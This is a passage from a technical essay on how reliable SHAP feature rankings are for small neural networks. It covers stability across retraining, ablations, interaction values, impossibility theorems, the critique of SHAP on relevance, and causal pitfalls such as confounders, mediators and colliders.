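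When they correlated the full rankings instead, logistic regression became the most stable model, at 0.917. The tree models scored only 0.76 to 0.79 because dozens of features with almost no importance kept changing places. The top-five overlap is more relevant if people will read only the first five features. As in the Breast Cancer experiments, each repetition used a new data split, so these figures don't isolate the effect of retraining.

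### Grouping collinear features

If the data can't separate two features, we can rank them as one, because their combined credit is steadier than the split between them. For each input, we should add the signed SHAP values within the group, take the absolute value of the sum, and then average over inputs. For the model x1 + 3·(x1 − x2) from the coin example, the marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) were 2 and −1.5, which add up to 0.5. Adding their absolute values would give 3.5 and make the group look seven times as important.

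An alternative is to treat the group as a single player, so that its features are always present or absent together. This avoids impossible combinations such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0. It can also give a different result from adding up the separate values. Take ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which is 1 only when all three features are 1. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3, so the values for x1 and x2 add up to 2/3. If x1 and x2 form a single player, that player and x3 each get 1/2. For collinear features I would use the single player, because the separate values depend on the network's outputs for inputs that never occur.

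We should choose the groups from the correlations between features, before looking at any SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues group features whose correlations are above 0.5 in absolute value, but that threshold is a convention. A group's total doesn't show which of its features the network uses.

### Deciding which features are tied

Suppose we have trained five networks and computed each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each of them. To compare two features, Caraker and colleagues take the difference in every network and compute

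Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation / √M)

where M is the number of networks. If the differences are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.06 and their standard deviation is 0.21, so Z is about 0.65. They treat pairs with Z below 1.96 as unstable. With only five networks, the usual t-test would require 2.78.

A large Z shows the average order is probably real, but a single retrained network may still reverse it. The paper's claimed flip rate of at most about 2.5% once Z reaches 1.96 doesn't follow from its own formula. Since Z is roughly √M times Δ/σ, a Z of 1.96 with five networks means Δ/σ is 0.88 and the flip rate is about 19%. It is better to report both Z and the share of networks that agree with the order.

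Comparing features within each network is important because their ranges across networks can overlap even when their order is the same in every network. Suppose x3 and x1 have importances of 3 and 2.5 in one network, and 2 and 1.5 in another. Their ranges overlap, but x3 is ahead by 0.5 in both networks. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about tree models, where the extremes of two features' intervals may come from different versions of the model.

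Testing every pair of ten features takes 45 tests. With five networks, a simple correction for that many tests would raise the required value from 2.78 to about 8.4. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) warns that such corrections drastically reduce the power to detect real differences. Training more networks increases power, as does testing only the pairs that matter for the conclusion.

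When the order of some features is unclear, we can report a range of ranks for each. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) calls this range a rank-set and computes confidence intervals that hold for all features at once. In the worked network at (1, 1, 1), x3 has rank 1, and x1 and x2 each have a range of 2 to 3. The method treats each explained input as an independent sample, so its intervals don't normally cover variation from retraining. They could if each sample were a separately trained network.

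A partial order, which leaves some features unranked relative to each other, is often enough. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) computes the range of SHAP values possible when we know the data's distribution only from a sample. For one entry in a housing dataset, a sample of 0.4% of the data was enough to show that median income and proximity to the ocean were the top two features. Showing that proximity to the ocean ranked first took a sample of 6.4%.

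Averaging the importances over many networks gives a steadier ranking. For f and g, the two features tie with an average of 0.5 each. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 2.71·σ²/Δ² networks to keep the chance of a reversed ranking below 5%. That means 11 networks if the gap Δ is half as large as σ, and 271 if it is a tenth as large. They generally advise using 25 networks, but that isn't always enough. In the XGBoost models, the order of worst perimeter and worst area still flipped 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. It never flipped with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was probably only one possible average.

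### A procedure for a small network

Small MLPs are cheap to train, so we can check most of this directly:

1. Choose the output, the groups of collinear features and a fixed set of held-out inputs. Use them for every network.
2. Take one network and compute its ranking with several backgrounds and, if the values are estimates, several coalition seeds. If the top features move, use more background rows or more coalitions until they stop.
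3. Train 10 to 25 networks on the same rows with different seeds, and leave out any that are clearly less accurate.
4. Compute the mean absolute SHAP values for each network with the same background. Divide them by their total, since a network with larger logits would otherwise dominate the average.
5. Compare the top-k sets, and count how often each important pair changes order.
6. Report features as tied if their order is unclear, and give the share of networks in which each feature reached the top k.

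With ten features, 100 background rows, 200 inputs and 20 networks, step 4 requires about 410 million network runs. These would take well under a minute at the speed Boetius and colleagues measured for a small network on a GPU.

If one of these networks is going into use, we should show its own ranking next to the average. A feature may rank first in that network and fifth on average, in which case the network's own ranking describes that network well but is a poor summary of what this kind of training usually produces. Training on resampled rows as well as new seeds would also test how much the ranking depends on the choice of data, but we could no longer tell how much of the change comes from the seed.

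## Testing the ranking against what the network does when inputs change

A stable ranking can still lead to wrong predictions about the effect of changing an input. The most direct check is single-feature ablation, which means replacing one feature with its baseline value, keeping the others fixed, and recording the change in output. At (1, 1, 1) the worked network's logit is 2.5. Replacing x1 or x2 with 0 lowers it by 4, and replacing x3 with 0 lowers it by 2.5. The SHAP values for x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 2 and 2.5, so x3 ranks first by SHAP value but last by ablation.

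Ablation measures what a feature contributes when it is added last, while SHAP averages that contribution over every position in the order. The three ablation effects sum to 10.5 rather than 6.5, so they aren't shares of the total, but they correctly predict what happens if x1 is missing.

The SHAP values can't predict this, because networks with the same SHAP values can respond differently. Compare the worked network with an additive one:

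z = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2.5·x3 − 4

At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), this network has the same logit of 2.5 and the same SHAP values of 2, 2 and 2.5.

| Features replaced by 0 | Drop in the worked network's logit | Drop in the additive network's logit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 2 |
| x2 | 4 | 2 |
| x3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 and x3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Without x1, the worked network's probability falls from 92% to 18%, which changes its decision. The additive network's probability falls only to 62%, so its decision stays the same.

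Ablating one feature at a time can also miss features that matter, as the 1 OR 1 example showed. The output ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) works as an OR gate for inputs of 0 and 1. At (1, 1), removing either feature alone changes nothing, although each has a SHAP value of 0.5 and removing both reduces the output from 1 to 0.

### Interaction values

The missing information is how the features work together, and some of it can be reported alongside the SHAP values. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) mentions Shapley interaction values, which describe the joint effects of pairs of features. For features i and j, the interaction value is

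φᵢⱼ = Σ (over S without i and j) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is what the two features add jointly beyond what each adds alone, and the first averages this over coalitions of the other features. In the worked network, the average is 4 for x1 and x2, the same interaction that Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method finds, and 0 for the other two pairs. In the additive network, it is 0 for all three pairs, so the two networks can be distinguished by these values.

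Each feature's SHAP value includes half of each interaction it has with another feature. Subtracting those halves leaves the feature's main effect, which in the worked network is 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 2.5 for x3. We can then recover the ablation effects. For example, removing x1 lowers the output by its main effect plus its full interaction with x2, or 0 + 4 = 4.

This method is exact only if no interaction involves more than two features. For ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) at (1, 1, 1), each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3 and each pair has an interaction value of 1/2, which leaves each feature with a main effect of −1/6. But adding a single feature to the baseline doesn't change the output. The method also predicts a drop of 5/6 when we remove one feature, but the true drop is 1.

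Ten features form 45 pairs, so there are many interaction values to read, but they take little computation. If we have already evaluated every coalition to get exact SHAP values, we can calculate the interaction values without running the network again.

### What a zero or a plus sign does not mean

A network can be sensitive to a feature whose SHAP value is zero. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean. If the output is 100·x1 + x2, with x1 at its mean and x2 one unit above its own, the SHAP value of x1 is 0 because x1 is typical for this input, and the SHAP value of x2 is 1. But raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 10, while raising x2 by 0.1 raises it by 0.1.

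A positive SHAP value also doesn't mean that raising the feature's value would raise the output. For example, if f(x) = x² and the baseline is 0, the SHAP value at x = −2 is +4, because the output is 4 there and 0 at the baseline. But raising x from −2 to −1 lowers the output to 1. The same happens in a small network that computes |x|, where the SHAP value at x = −2 is +2 and the slope is −1.

In that example we could fix the sign by dividing the SHAP value by x minus the baseline, which gives the average slope between the two points. For x² this is 4/(−2) = −2, so at least the sign is right. This fix fails when the output rises and then falls as the feature moves from the baseline to the input.

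### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that no repair of this kind works in general. The proof assumes that the attribution method is complete, which is another name for efficiency, and linear, which includes additivity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The proof also assumes a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

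For SHAP, one extra hidden unit per feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Consider ReLU(1 − 2x), which is 1 at x = 0 and stays at 0 once x reaches 0.5. Adding a multiple of it to a network changes the output near the baseline of 0 but leaves everything near x = 1 as it was. Each output below is 1 at the input x = 1:

| Output | Slope near x = 1 | Output at the baseline | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
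| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x + ReLU(1 − 2x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x + 3·ReLU(1 − 2x) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 − x − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three models behave identically near the input but have SHAP values of 1, 0 and −2. The first and last models have the same SHAP value but slope in opposite directions.

With several features, we start from any network that behaves as we want near the input and add one such unit for each feature. SHAP values are additive, so the unit for x1 changes only the SHAP value of x1, and we can choose its weight to reach any target. This also works with a background dataset, as long as some background rows lie outside the neighbourhood we want to keep unchanged. We can therefore set local behaviour and SHAP values independently.

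Because of that independence, the attributions are no better than random guessing. Suppose someone uses a rule to predict from SHAP values whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is how often the prediction is yes when the output would rise, and specificity is how often it is no when the output would not. Someone who ignores the SHAP values and guesses yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever the percentage.

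Two networks can have the same SHAP values even though one's output rises and the other's falls. The rule must answer yes with the same probability, p, for both, so it is right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p, which again adds up to 1. The construction gives such a pair for any SHAP values, so no rule can guarantee a total above 1.

### Does it matter for trained networks?

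One objection is that this is a worst case. A guarantee that fails for some networks may still hold for nearly all the networks that training produces, and nobody trains a network with extra units designed to make SHAP values misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small ReLU networks trained on tabular data. The two tasks were to determine which direction to move a feature to improve the outcome (recourse) and whether the output depends on a feature at all near the input (spurious features). SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did better.

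The problem in the x² example also occurs in realistic networks that are working correctly, because many real relationships are U-shaped. If both unusually low and unusually high body temperatures point to illness, a temperature of 34 °C will have a positive SHAP value in a well-trained classifier, yet warming the patient will lower the score.

A better objection is that SHAP was never meant to answer local questions. Its values divide the difference between this output and the output on a background among the features, and the theorem doesn't affect that division. I think this defends the mathematics but not the way people use the values. American lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, and they typically pick those reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME. An applicant who is given "high credit utilization" as a reason will assume that lowering it would help. The objection also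 doesn't cover the two networks at the start of this section, which differ in what happens when x1 goes all the way back to its baseline.

Switching to another attribution method won't remove the difficulty entirely. Fokkema (2023) proves that no method can always point to changes that help the user and also be robust, meaning that similar inputs always get similar attributions. Counterexamples exist for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose x is above 1 or below −1. An applicant at 0.01 should raise x and an applicant at −0.01 should lower it, so two nearly identical applicants need opposite advice.

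Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out what a small change would do. This is especially easy with a small network.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. To change the prediction by changing as few features as possible, we never need to change an irrelevant one.

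Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a compact example, a regression tree with two yes-or-no features. A network with two hidden units computes the same function:

z = 1 − 1.5·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever x2 is, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. To compute SHAP values, we treat all four rows as equally likely. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with x1 fixed at 1, 1.25 with x2 fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed at 1.

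Adding x1 first raises the output by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the output by 0.25, so its SHAP value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding x2 first raises the output by 0.5, and adding it second does nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore ranks x2 above x1, even though x1 determines the prediction and x2 can't affect it.

The published article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a similar example in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. The predictor outputs 1 for every honours student. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the SHAP values are 0 for honours, 0.083 for the household and −0.5 for the subject. The article then changes only the predictions for non-honours arts students, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3. The science student's values become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, which moves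 honours from last place to first in the ranking.

This also happens outside constructed examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined a published medical decision tree with nine features, such as age, neck stiffness and seizures. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs (about a fifth), at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. This fraction counts all inputs equally, including combinations of feature values that few patients would have.

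A complete reversal, in which every relevant feature gets a SHAP value of zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one, is rarer. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports results for every non-constant Boolean function of four features. The most common type of mismatch between SHAP values and relevance appeared in over 99% of these functions, another type appeared in only 1.9%, and a complete reversal appeared in none.

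*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument beyond discrete outputs to continuous and differentiable regression models. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model with two features, x1 and x2, each between −0.5 and 1.5. Its output equals x1 when x1 is at least 0.5. Near the input (1, 1), raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and changing x2 has no effect. Yet the SHAP values are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, because of how the model behaves when x1 is below 0.5. This is an example of the mismatch that Bilodeau and colleagues prove possible.

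### What counts as irrelevant

Much of the dispute is about what "irrelevant" means. In *The Explanation Game* (2019), Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model never uses gets a SHAP value of zero when the values for absent features come from reference inputs. The two-feature network does use x2, since changing x2 when x1 is 0 moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5. Marques-Silva and Huang call x2 irrelevant only to the prediction made when x1 is 1. The SHAP calculation for that prediction also includes coalitions in which x1 is absent, and x2 affects the output in those.

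Critics can fairly reply that people have been promised more. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) cites the paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which states that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take this to mean the specific prediction being explained. The zero that x1 receives doesn't show that x1 has no effect. The null-player property guarantees a zero for features with no effect, but a feature can also get zero because its large effects cancel.

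Whether x2 is relevant also depends on whether 1.5 and 1 count as different predictions. Suppose z is a logit, and the classifier answers yes whenever z is above 0. The outputs become no, yes, yes and yes. Fixing x2 at 1 now guarantees a yes as well, so both features are relevant. The SHAP values for the decision are 1/8 each, as in the 1 OR 1 example, and the disagreement disappears. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) acknowledge the criticism that some of their earlier examples treated class labels as numbers. This criticism is weaker for the yes-or-no functions, where mismatches remain common.

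### Corrected scores and nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and his coauthors don't want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the value function, and replace it with one that has only two possible values:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The resulting Shapley values are called corrected SHAP scores. Adding a feature can make a set sufficient but can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so each contribution is 0 or 1. A feature's score is the share of orderings in which adding it makes the set sufficient. Irrelevant features always score 0. In the two-feature network, for a predicted output of 1, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

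This correction replaces the average over absent features with a worst case. A coalition counts only if no values of the absent features could change the prediction. In the worked network, the worst case is when the absent features are 0, so the corrected scores match the SHAP values for the decision with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and are just as sensitive to small changes in the network's constant.

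The corrected scores lose a good deal of information. They are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. They are the same whether a feature keeps the logit just above the threshold or far above it. Because a single exception makes a set insufficient, an extremely unlikely combination of absent features can affect the scores as much as a common one.

They are also harder to compute for a neural network, because they require a proof that no values of the absent features change the prediction. In a talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Marques-Silva listed neural networks among the models for which logic-based explanations were still hard in practice in 2022. With ten yes-or-no features, we can check all 1,024 inputs. With continuous features, the interval calculations behind VeriSHAP could settle many cases.

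Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, avoids the proof by checking a sample of inputs. It accepts a set of features as sufficient unless some row in the sample matches the input on all of them but has a different prediction. It then estimates the scores from random orders of the features. In their experiments, they required an error of at most 0.0015 with 98.5% probability, which takes up to about 660,000 orders by the usual normal approximation.

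A sample can miss the row that would have ruled out a set of features. If no other row shares any of the input's feature values, all the features tie, as they do in conditional SHAP with exact matching. nuSHAP lets the user define how close two values must be to count as a match, which helps but adds another choice to justify.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the shap library on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST. They scored the similarity of the two rankings from 0 to 1, giving most of the weight to the top few features. The average similarity was 0.84 on the iris data, about 0.7 on mux6, between 0.3 and 0.4 on the census data, below 0.1 on coil2000 and 0 on MNIST. The papers describe these results as essentially no correlation, which fits coil2000 and MNIST much better than iris and mux6. However, iris has only four features, so even unrelated rankings would overlap a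 lot.

Low similarity shows that the two tools measure different things, but it doesn't by itself show which ranking is more useful. The shap library was also sampling on the larger datasets, so some of the disagreement may be estimation error. The models were logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a convolutional network; none was an MLP.

### How defenders of SHAP reply

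Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who accept that SHAP has limitations but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. They are right that citations are not evidence about a particular network. But if later experiments confirmed a discovery, it doesn't become doubtful because researchers used SHAP to decide where to look.

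Other researchers suggest having domain experts review the results. Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models. Experts can also judge only whether a ranking fits what is known in a field such as medicine or finance, not whether it reflects how the network uses its inputs. If the network relies on an implausible feature, a correct ranking should look implausible to them.

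The stronger, narrower defence, from Merrick and Taly's proof, is that SHAP values have a precise meaning relative to a background, and the values in the critics' examples are correct in that sense. I think this settles the mathematical question in SHAP's favour, but the critics are right about practical use. Anyone who wants to know which features guarantee a decision should test for sufficiency, or, to learn the effect of changing an input, should change it and rerun the network.

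### Sweeping one input and ablating pairs

To sweep a feature, we move it across its range while holding the others at their actual values, and plot the logit. In the worked network at (1, 1, 1), sweeping x1 from 0 to 1 gives a logit of 4·x1 − 1.5, which crosses zero at x1 = 0.375. Sweeping x3 gives 2.5·x3, which never goes below zero. So lowering x1 can turn the prediction into a no, but lowering x3 can't, even though x3 has the largest SHAP value.

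A sweep would also have revealed the U-shape of x² and the bends in the four models that illustrated the theorem. But each sweep describes only one input. At (1, 0, 1), the logit stays at −1.5 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, because h1 also requires x2. It therefore helps to sweep each feature at many inputs and plot the curves together. Fifty values for each of ten features at 200 inputs take 100,000 runs, which a small network can finish in moments. If two features are collinear, part of a sweep will cover combinations that never occur, so the plot should mark where there is real data.

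Pair ablations reveal which features back each other up and which depend on each other. We compare the drop from removing two features with the sum of their separate drops:

| Situation | Separate drops | Drop for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x3 in the worked network | 4 and 2.5 | 6.5 |
| x1 and x2 in the worked network (AND) | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| x1 and x2 in the OR gate | 0 and 0 | 1 |

If the drop from ablating both features equals the sum of their single drops, the features act separately on this input. Features that affect the output only in combination typically give a smaller drop, and features that can replace each other typically give a larger one. With ten features, all the single and pair ablations take 55 runs per baseline. The results depend on the replacement value, as SHAP values do, so we should repeat the test with several background rows.

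Computing exact SHAP values for ten features by enumeration also gives the result of every ablation, because the 1,024 coalition outputs v(S) include the output after removing any set of features. A program that saves these outputs, rather than only adding them to running totals, can look up the smallest set of features whose removal changes the decision.

### Reading and ablating hidden units

In a network with one hidden layer, the logit is a constant plus the sum of each hidden unit's activation times its outgoing weight. At the input (1, 1, 1), h1 contributes 4 and h2 contributes 2.5. We can calculate these numbers without averaging over coalitions. The incoming weights show which features each unit uses.

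Setting h1 to zero and leaving h2 unchanged lowers the logit by 4, the same drop as removing x1, x2 or both. This supports the idea that the two features affect the logit only through h1. For the film-review probe of Xie and Al-Moubayed, this test would take 32 runs per sentence, one for each hidden unit. In a deeper network, we have to run the later layers again after each change, because a unit's effect depends on the units in those layers.

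Ablating a unit shows how the network is wired, which may be more complicated than the function it computes. For example, a network could compute 2.5·ReLU(x3) using two units that each compute ReLU(x3) and have outgoing weights of 5 and −2.5. At x3 = 1, removing the first unit lowers the logit by 5 and removing the second raises it by 2.5, although together they contribute only 2.5. It is therefore best to ablate units that switch on for the same inputs both separately and together.

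Naming what a unit does is harder than measuring its effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so individual units may not be the natural parts of a network. It describes three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. In a small network, we can test a description with inputs chosen to prove it wrong. If h1 means "x1 and x2", it should stay off whenever x2 is 0. It stays off for x1 between 0 and 1, but at (2, 0, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is 1 and the unit switches on.

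## Reading a ranking as evidence about causes in the world

The ablations and sweeps in the last section changed the network's inputs. People who read a feature ranking often want to change something outside the network, such as a patient's health or a customer's decision to stay. To do that, they need to know what causes the outcome, but a network can predict an outcome very well from features that have no effect on it.

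### Three questions about one feature

Suppose a network predicts heart attacks, and weight is near the top of its ranking. A doctor who reads the ranking could be asking any of these questions:

- Overwriting the input: what happens to the network's output if we type in a lower weight and leave the other numbers as they are?
- Changing the feature: what happens to the output if the patient loses weight, so that blood pressure and other measurements change as well?
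- Changing the outcome: what happens to the patient's risk of a heart attack if the patient loses weight?

Ablation answers the question about overwriting, and marginal SHAP values divide up the output using the same kind of overwritten inputs. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values only with respect to the algorithm's inputs, so their defence doesn't extend to the other two questions.

To answer those, we need a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The expression do(X = 1) means someone sets X to 1 by hand. In the graph, we erase every arrow into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes, and leave the other arrows alone. The probability of an outcome can differ depending on whether we observe X = 1 or set X to 1. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but turning the needle by hand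 doesn't change the chance of a storm.

### A common cause

Let Z be a fair coin, and let X and Y each copy Z with probability 0.9 and take the opposite value otherwise. Z could be hot weather, X high ice cream sales and Y a drowning. Z is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y correlate. The network takes only X as input and predicts the probability that Y is 1.

When X is 1, Z is 1 with probability 0.9, so the probability that Y is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A well-trained network therefore outputs 0.82 for X = 1 and 0.18 for X = 0, with an average of 0.5. At X = 1, the SHAP value of X is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

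Setting X to 1 doesn't change Z, so Y still equals 1 with probability 0.5. Closing the ice cream stands would not save anyone. A better calculation wouldn't help, because the SHAP value is already exact and the marginal and conditional versions agree when there is only one feature. Efficiency requires the SHAP values to add up to 0.32, and X is the only feature, so its SHAP value must be 0.32.

### A cause that works through another feature

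Let X be a fair coin, M a copy of X with probability 0.9, and Y a copy of M with probability 0.9. For example, X could be vaccination, M antibodies in the blood, and Y protection from infection. M is a mediator because X affects Y only through M.

This time the network takes both X and M as inputs. Once we know M, X adds no information about Y, so the best classifier outputs 0.9 when M is 1 and 0.1 when M is 0. At X = M = 1, the marginal SHAP values are 0.4 for M and 0 for X. A funder who relied on this ranking would cancel the vaccination programme, even though setting X to 1 raises the chance that Y is 1 from 0.5 to 0.82.

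The two examples give opposite answers to the questions about overwriting X and about changing the outcome:

| Effect of changing X from 0 to 1 | Common cause | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Output when we overwrite the input | 0.18 to 0.82 | no change |
| Average output when X changes in the world | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Chance that Y is 1 | no change | 0.18 to 0.82 |

More data can't settle whether setting X would affect Y. Suppose we reverse the arrow between X and M, so that M is the fair coin and X and Y each copy it. Every combination of X, M and Y is as frequent as before, so the training data, the best network and its SHAP values are the same. But setting X now has no effect on Y. We know that vaccinations cause antibodies, and not the reverse, because of knowledge about vaccines that isn't in the data.

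### Colliders and suppressor variables

The features in the next example include an effect of the outcome, which is common in diagnosis. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated.

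Arrows from C and from Y meet at G, which makes G a collider. Two causes of a collider can be independent and still become correlated once we know the collider's value. For a glucose reading of 135, the formula gives these chances of diabetes:

| Carbohydrate in the breakfast | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|
| not known | 37% |
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

A large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so we no longer need diabetes to explain it. C is a suppressor variable. We can't use it to predict diabetes on its own, but a classifier can use it to remove the part of the glucose reading that came from breakfast.

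The best classifier's logit is 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7. Since this is linear, the marginal SHAP value of C is −0.16 times C's difference from its average, or −6.4 when C is 100. A reader might conclude from this negative value that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

The value of −6.4 correctly describes how the logit changes if we type in 100 instead of 60 and keep the same glucose reading. But if the patient actually eats 40 more units of carbohydrate, glucose rises by 16, which adds 6.4 to the logit and cancels the drop. The output then stays the same on average, as does the patient's chance of having diabetes.

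Colliders can also reverse the sign of a real cause's contribution. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from about 12% at a BMI of 25 to 18% at 30. BMI and diabetes both raise two blood sugar measurements, which are also features. Shapley values based on conditional expectations were negative for high BMI, because among people with the same blood sugar, a high BMI accounts for more of it and so makes diabetes less likely.

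### Benchmarks with suppressor variables

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influences the prediction may wrongly conclude that it influences the disease.

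To test explanation methods on such features, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the two left corners, and unrelated noise with a fixed pattern appeared in the two upper corners. The upper right corner therefore held no information about the class, but it helped a classifier remove that noise from the upper left. The mean absolute SHAP values across images were substantial in the upper right corner, even when the classifier was almost perfect. All the classifiers in this test were linear.

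*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to neural networks, including an MLP with four fully connected layers and ReLU units. The networks had to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks in images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 40,000 images for each version of the task. One version was linear, and the others multiplied the blocks with the background, moved and rotated the blocks, or posed an XOR problem in which the class depended on whether the two shapes had the same sign. The MLP's average test accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%.

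The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlate, so pixels outside a shape carry information about the noise inside it and become suppressors. Explanations were usually worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. This held for most of the sixteen methods, which included GradientSHAP. On the moving shapes and the XOR task with smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, matched the shapes better than nearly all the explanation methods did.

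The comparison between backgrounds doesn't fully isolate the effect of suppressors. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes to keep the tasks solvable, and in three of the four versions the shapes were weaker against smoothed noise. Weaker shapes may be harder to locate even without suppressors. GradientSHAP also only approximates SHAP values, so some of its errors may come from the approximation.

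Both benchmarks count credit given to a feature as a false positive if the feature has no statistical relation to the class. This standard is fair for a reader who wants to learn about the disease but wrong for one who wants to know what the network uses, because a network that uses a suppressor to subtract noise does depend on it. The standard also doesn't test for causes, since a feature such as ice cream sales can be correlated with an outcome without causing it.

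One remedy is to score each feature by its own relation to the outcome, which gives a suppressor a score of zero. Martin and Haufe describe several proposals as taking this approach, including *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which tests its method on the XAI-TRIS images and on brain scans with artificial lesions. The approach has a weakness with XOR, where Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin scores zero because it is unrelated to Y on its own, even though the two coins together determine Y.

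Another proposal changes the value function to R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that the resulting Shapley value is exactly zero for the suppressor in a two-feature example. Martin and Haufe reply that this result holds only for that example and a particular approximation. If we refit the model for every set of features, adding a suppressor to the feature whose noise it removes improves the fit, so the suppressor gets credit again.

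### Asymmetric Shapley values

If we know something about the causal graph, the simplest way to use it in the calculation is to restrict the orders in which features arrive. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry property but keeps efficiency, additivity and the null-player property. The method fills in absent features with the conditional value function.

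In the vaccination example, the only permitted order is X, then M. Knowing X = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.82, so X gets 0.32. Adding M = 1 raises it to 0.9, so M gets 0.08. The attribution to X is now the full average change in output when someone sets X to 1.

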